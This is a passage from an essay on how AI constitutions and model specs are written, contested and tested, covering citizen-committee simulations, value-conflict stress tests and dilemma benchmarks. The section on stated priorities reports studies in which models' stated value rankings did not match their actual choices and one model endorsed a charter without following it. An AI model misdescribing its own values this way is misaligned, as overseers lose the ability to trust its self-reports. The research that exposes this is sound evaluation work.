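For a contested provision, the minority's wording becomes part of the constitution, with the same standing as the majority's. Beltoft and colleagues want the same body to draft both texts, because a minority version written by someone else is likely to be worse. Depending on the setting, a model applying a contested provision might present both views, follow the main text unless a deployment calls for the minority's, or leave the decision to a person.

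This would preserve information that a single list of principles discards and show whether one group keeps losing. However, a contested label requires a disagreement over values that is shared by a group. A patient who alone notices a problem can propose a provision, but she can't have her objection recorded as a minority text until others share it.

So far, only simulated citizens have used the procedure. Beltoft and colleagues modelled 1,000 of them, some honest and some trying to fill the constitution with harmful provisions. The committee had 50 members, half of them developers and half citizens drawn by lot. An honest member voted for a harmful proposal by mistake 15% of the time, while a bad actor did so on purpose 95% of the time. If b is the number of bad actors on the committee, a harmful proposal can expect this many votes:

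0.95b + 0.15(50 − b) = 7.5 + 0.8b

A harmful provision needs 25 votes to pass, which takes about 22 bad actors. In the model, every developer is honest, so all 22 must come from the 25 citizen seats. As a result, when up to 55% of citizens pushed harmful content, no more than a tenth of the provisions were harmful in at least 95% of runs. When 60% did, more than a quarter of the runs failed.

Giving developers 75% of the seats almost eliminated the problem. With only 12 or 13 citizens on the committee, even a wholly hostile group would raise the expected vote to about 17 or 18. But this protection depends on the assumption about developers. The simulation never has the company try to capture the document, a risk that worries many advocates of public participation. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that the extra seats reduce citizens' power.

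Even with no bad actors in the simulation, 23% of harmless proposals hadn't made it into the document by the end. The committee could handle 20 items per round, and citizens submitted 20 new proposals per round in addition to any challenges to old ones. A real committee would face harder decisions, because people often disagree about which proposals are harmful, while every simulated proposal was either harmful or harmless. Beltoft and colleagues leave a trial with citizens, and the repeated training it would require, to future work.

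### Who should write these documents

A commentary by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, observes that AI constitutions don't come from a democratic process that would signal the consent of the governed. Citing Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed, it adds that no independent body settles disputes over what a constitution means. The company that writes the rules also interprets them and judges whether its model has followed them.

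Beltoft and colleagues go further and call the current version of Claude's constitution illegitimate. The 2023 version borrowed from recognised sources, such as the United Nations' declaration of human rights. In the current one, Anthropic argues for its values directly and addresses Claude more than the public. This criticism overstates the legitimacy of the older version, because Anthropic's researchers chose those sources themselves, and one of them was Apple's terms of service, which the public hadn't voted on either. Anthropic gives its reasons in the current version, so readers can at least dispute them.

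Others object to the particular people involved. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, focuses on the moral views of the ethicists who shape Claude. Someone would raise a similar objection to almost any small group of authors. This is a reason to want more varied authors, but a person's theory of morality is a poor guide to which rules they would write, since two people who disagree about whether morality is objective may both want a patient's secrets kept.

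There is a serious case for letting developers write the specification. Carlsmith points out that without a single document, different teams in a large company may each decide part of a model's behaviour without anyone checking whether the parts fit together. A long text assembled from thousands of suggestions could easily contradict itself. Developers also know what training can achieve and see risks that no participant would meet in one conversation. Carlsmith hopes for a variety of published constitutions, which would let people choose a model whose aims they share.

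That choice works well for direct stakeholders, but it does little for indirect stakeholders like Ana, who need some other way to be heard. The clinic chooses the model, and she may never learn which one it is.

Governments could speak for stakeholders. McMullan and Frazier (2026) note in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the US federal government has become intensely interested in the values of AI models and has addressed them in executive orders and procurement rules. But a law dictating what a company's AI constitution must contain raises a free speech problem under the First Amendment. A government that builds its own model doesn't have to dictate to a company, but it could still impose the majority's values on everyone else.

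The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of public input. Members of the public are well placed to report how a model affects them, and a company can collect such reports without a vote on every sentence. Deciding between conflicting values requires more authority, and the critics have the better argument here because a company has an obvious interest in the result. Beltoft and colleagues rate most public input, including the kind they propose, as tokenism on a well-known scale of participation, because those in power don't have to act on it. A company could give public input more weight by publishing every proposal with its decision and the reason for it.

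In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026), Kembery, Lambert and colleagues report that little independent guidance exists on writing model specifications. They offer some of their own and identify eight open problems.

### Testing specifications with conflicts between values

Researchers can look for gaps in any specification by inventing situations in which its principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with more than 3,000 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's conversations. They used language models to write requests for which no response could satisfy both values in a pair. For many pairs, the models also wrote versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

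The researchers put the scenarios to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A language model scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each of the two values. The standard deviation of the scores measures how much the models disagreed. For example, a doctor might ask for a full summary of Ana's file to send to her physiotherapist, which sets completeness against discretion. The standard deviation is 0 if all 12 responses score 3 for discretion, and 2 if six score 1 and six score 5.

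The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. That alone doesn't reveal a fault in any specification, because companies may want different things. OpenAI's models provide a better test because they share a published Spec. Zhang and colleagues tested five of them and found that scenarios in which all five broke the Spec were five to 13 times as common where disagreement was high as elsewhere.

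When they read such cases, they found principles that contradict each other. For example, a model can't always assume that a user means well and also avoid every response that could help someone do harm. They also found places where the Spec was so coarse that responses differing greatly in usefulness all complied.

Three leading models judged whether responses complied with the Spec, and their agreement was only 0.42 out of 1. Some of the recorded violations may therefore be disputes about what the text means. That uncertainty is a reason to rewrite a passage, as is the discretion that annotators have when principles conflict.

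Scenarios like these take few resources to run, and a developer can use them to find contradictions before training. They are much less effective at finding omitted values. If every company has overlooked a concern, all 12 models may fail to address it in the same way, and the disagreement score will be low. The list of values is similarly limited because it came from what Claude expressed in conversation, so it leaves out any value Claude never expressed. Adding values from interviews with patients, shopkeepers or bus drivers would be a simple improvement, and would connect the elicitation studies to the testing of specifications.

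All 12 models are also well out of date, and both companies have since rewritten their documents, so the contradictions may be gone. Anyone repeating the test could start with the ten possible pairs of the new Spec's five values.

### Stated priorities and choices in dilemmas

A model's description of its own values is no substitute for such tests. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the values models stated with the values their choices showed. They built AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions that serve different values. For example, one action might serve truthfulness and the other care for the sick. They sorted the values into 16 classes, treated each choice as a match won by the values behind the chosen action, and calculated a ranking from many such matches.

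The researchers also asked models directly which values they prioritize. For two models from 2025, the stated rankings didn't match the rankings calculated from their choices. This fits the earlier findings that one model endorsed its shipping charter without following it, and that survey participants' priorities poorly predicted which responses they liked.

A calculated ranking is an average, so it would hide a model that, like many people, ranks values differently in different situations. Choosing an action in a written dilemma is also still only answering a question, because the choice has no consequences. However, Chiu and colleagues found that the rankings helped predict how models responded to harmful requests in a separate test, HarmBench, which is some evidence that the choices matter. The safest course for the clinic is to test the actual task by giving the model recordings of consultations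 and counting what appears in the notes.

### What behaviour can show without the training data

If a company publishes a principle of discretion and its deployed model keeps including irrelevant secrets in its notes, the model does not reliably follow that principle, whatever happened in training. If the model is discreet, the reason is harder to identify, because its discretion may come from ordinary medical writing, earlier training or instructions that the company adds to each conversation. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders would need to compare it with a second model trained without the principle, which they don't have.

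Comparing a model's behavior before and after a change to its specification gives partial evidence of the specification's effect. Suppose a developer adds a rule against including sensitive details in notes, and its model goes from omitting them in 30% of notes before the update to 45% afterwards. Over the same months, models from companies that made no such change go from 32% to 42%. General progress could account for ten of the 15 percentage points, which leaves five for the rule. Even those five could come from something else in the same update, so the comparison is more convincing when the test also covers values for which the developer did not change the specification.

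The effect of an unusual provision is easier to trace than that of a common one. Almost any developer would train a model not to insult people, but far fewer would think of the new Spec's rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. If OpenAI's models began to do this after the rule appeared and other companies' models didn't, the rule would be a plausible cause.

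Developers' own reports need similar care. In early 2025 OpenAI announced that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024. It attributed most of the gain to better alignment but acknowledged that policy changes might explain some of it. A company can raise such a score without altering the model, by rewriting a rule to match what the model already does. Scoring the old and new models against both versions of the Spec would distinguish these explanations. If the new model does better under each version, its behaviour has improved.

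None of these comparisons shows where a missing value was lost. Ana's concern could be clear in the principle but absent from the prompts, or present in the labels but too weak in the reward to affect the notes. To let outsiders check without releasing its data, a developer could publish the number of training examples that involved each principle, and the reward model's scores for a few hundred pairs of responses that differ in a single respect. For the clinic's rule, each pair would be two notes, identical except for the remark about drinking.
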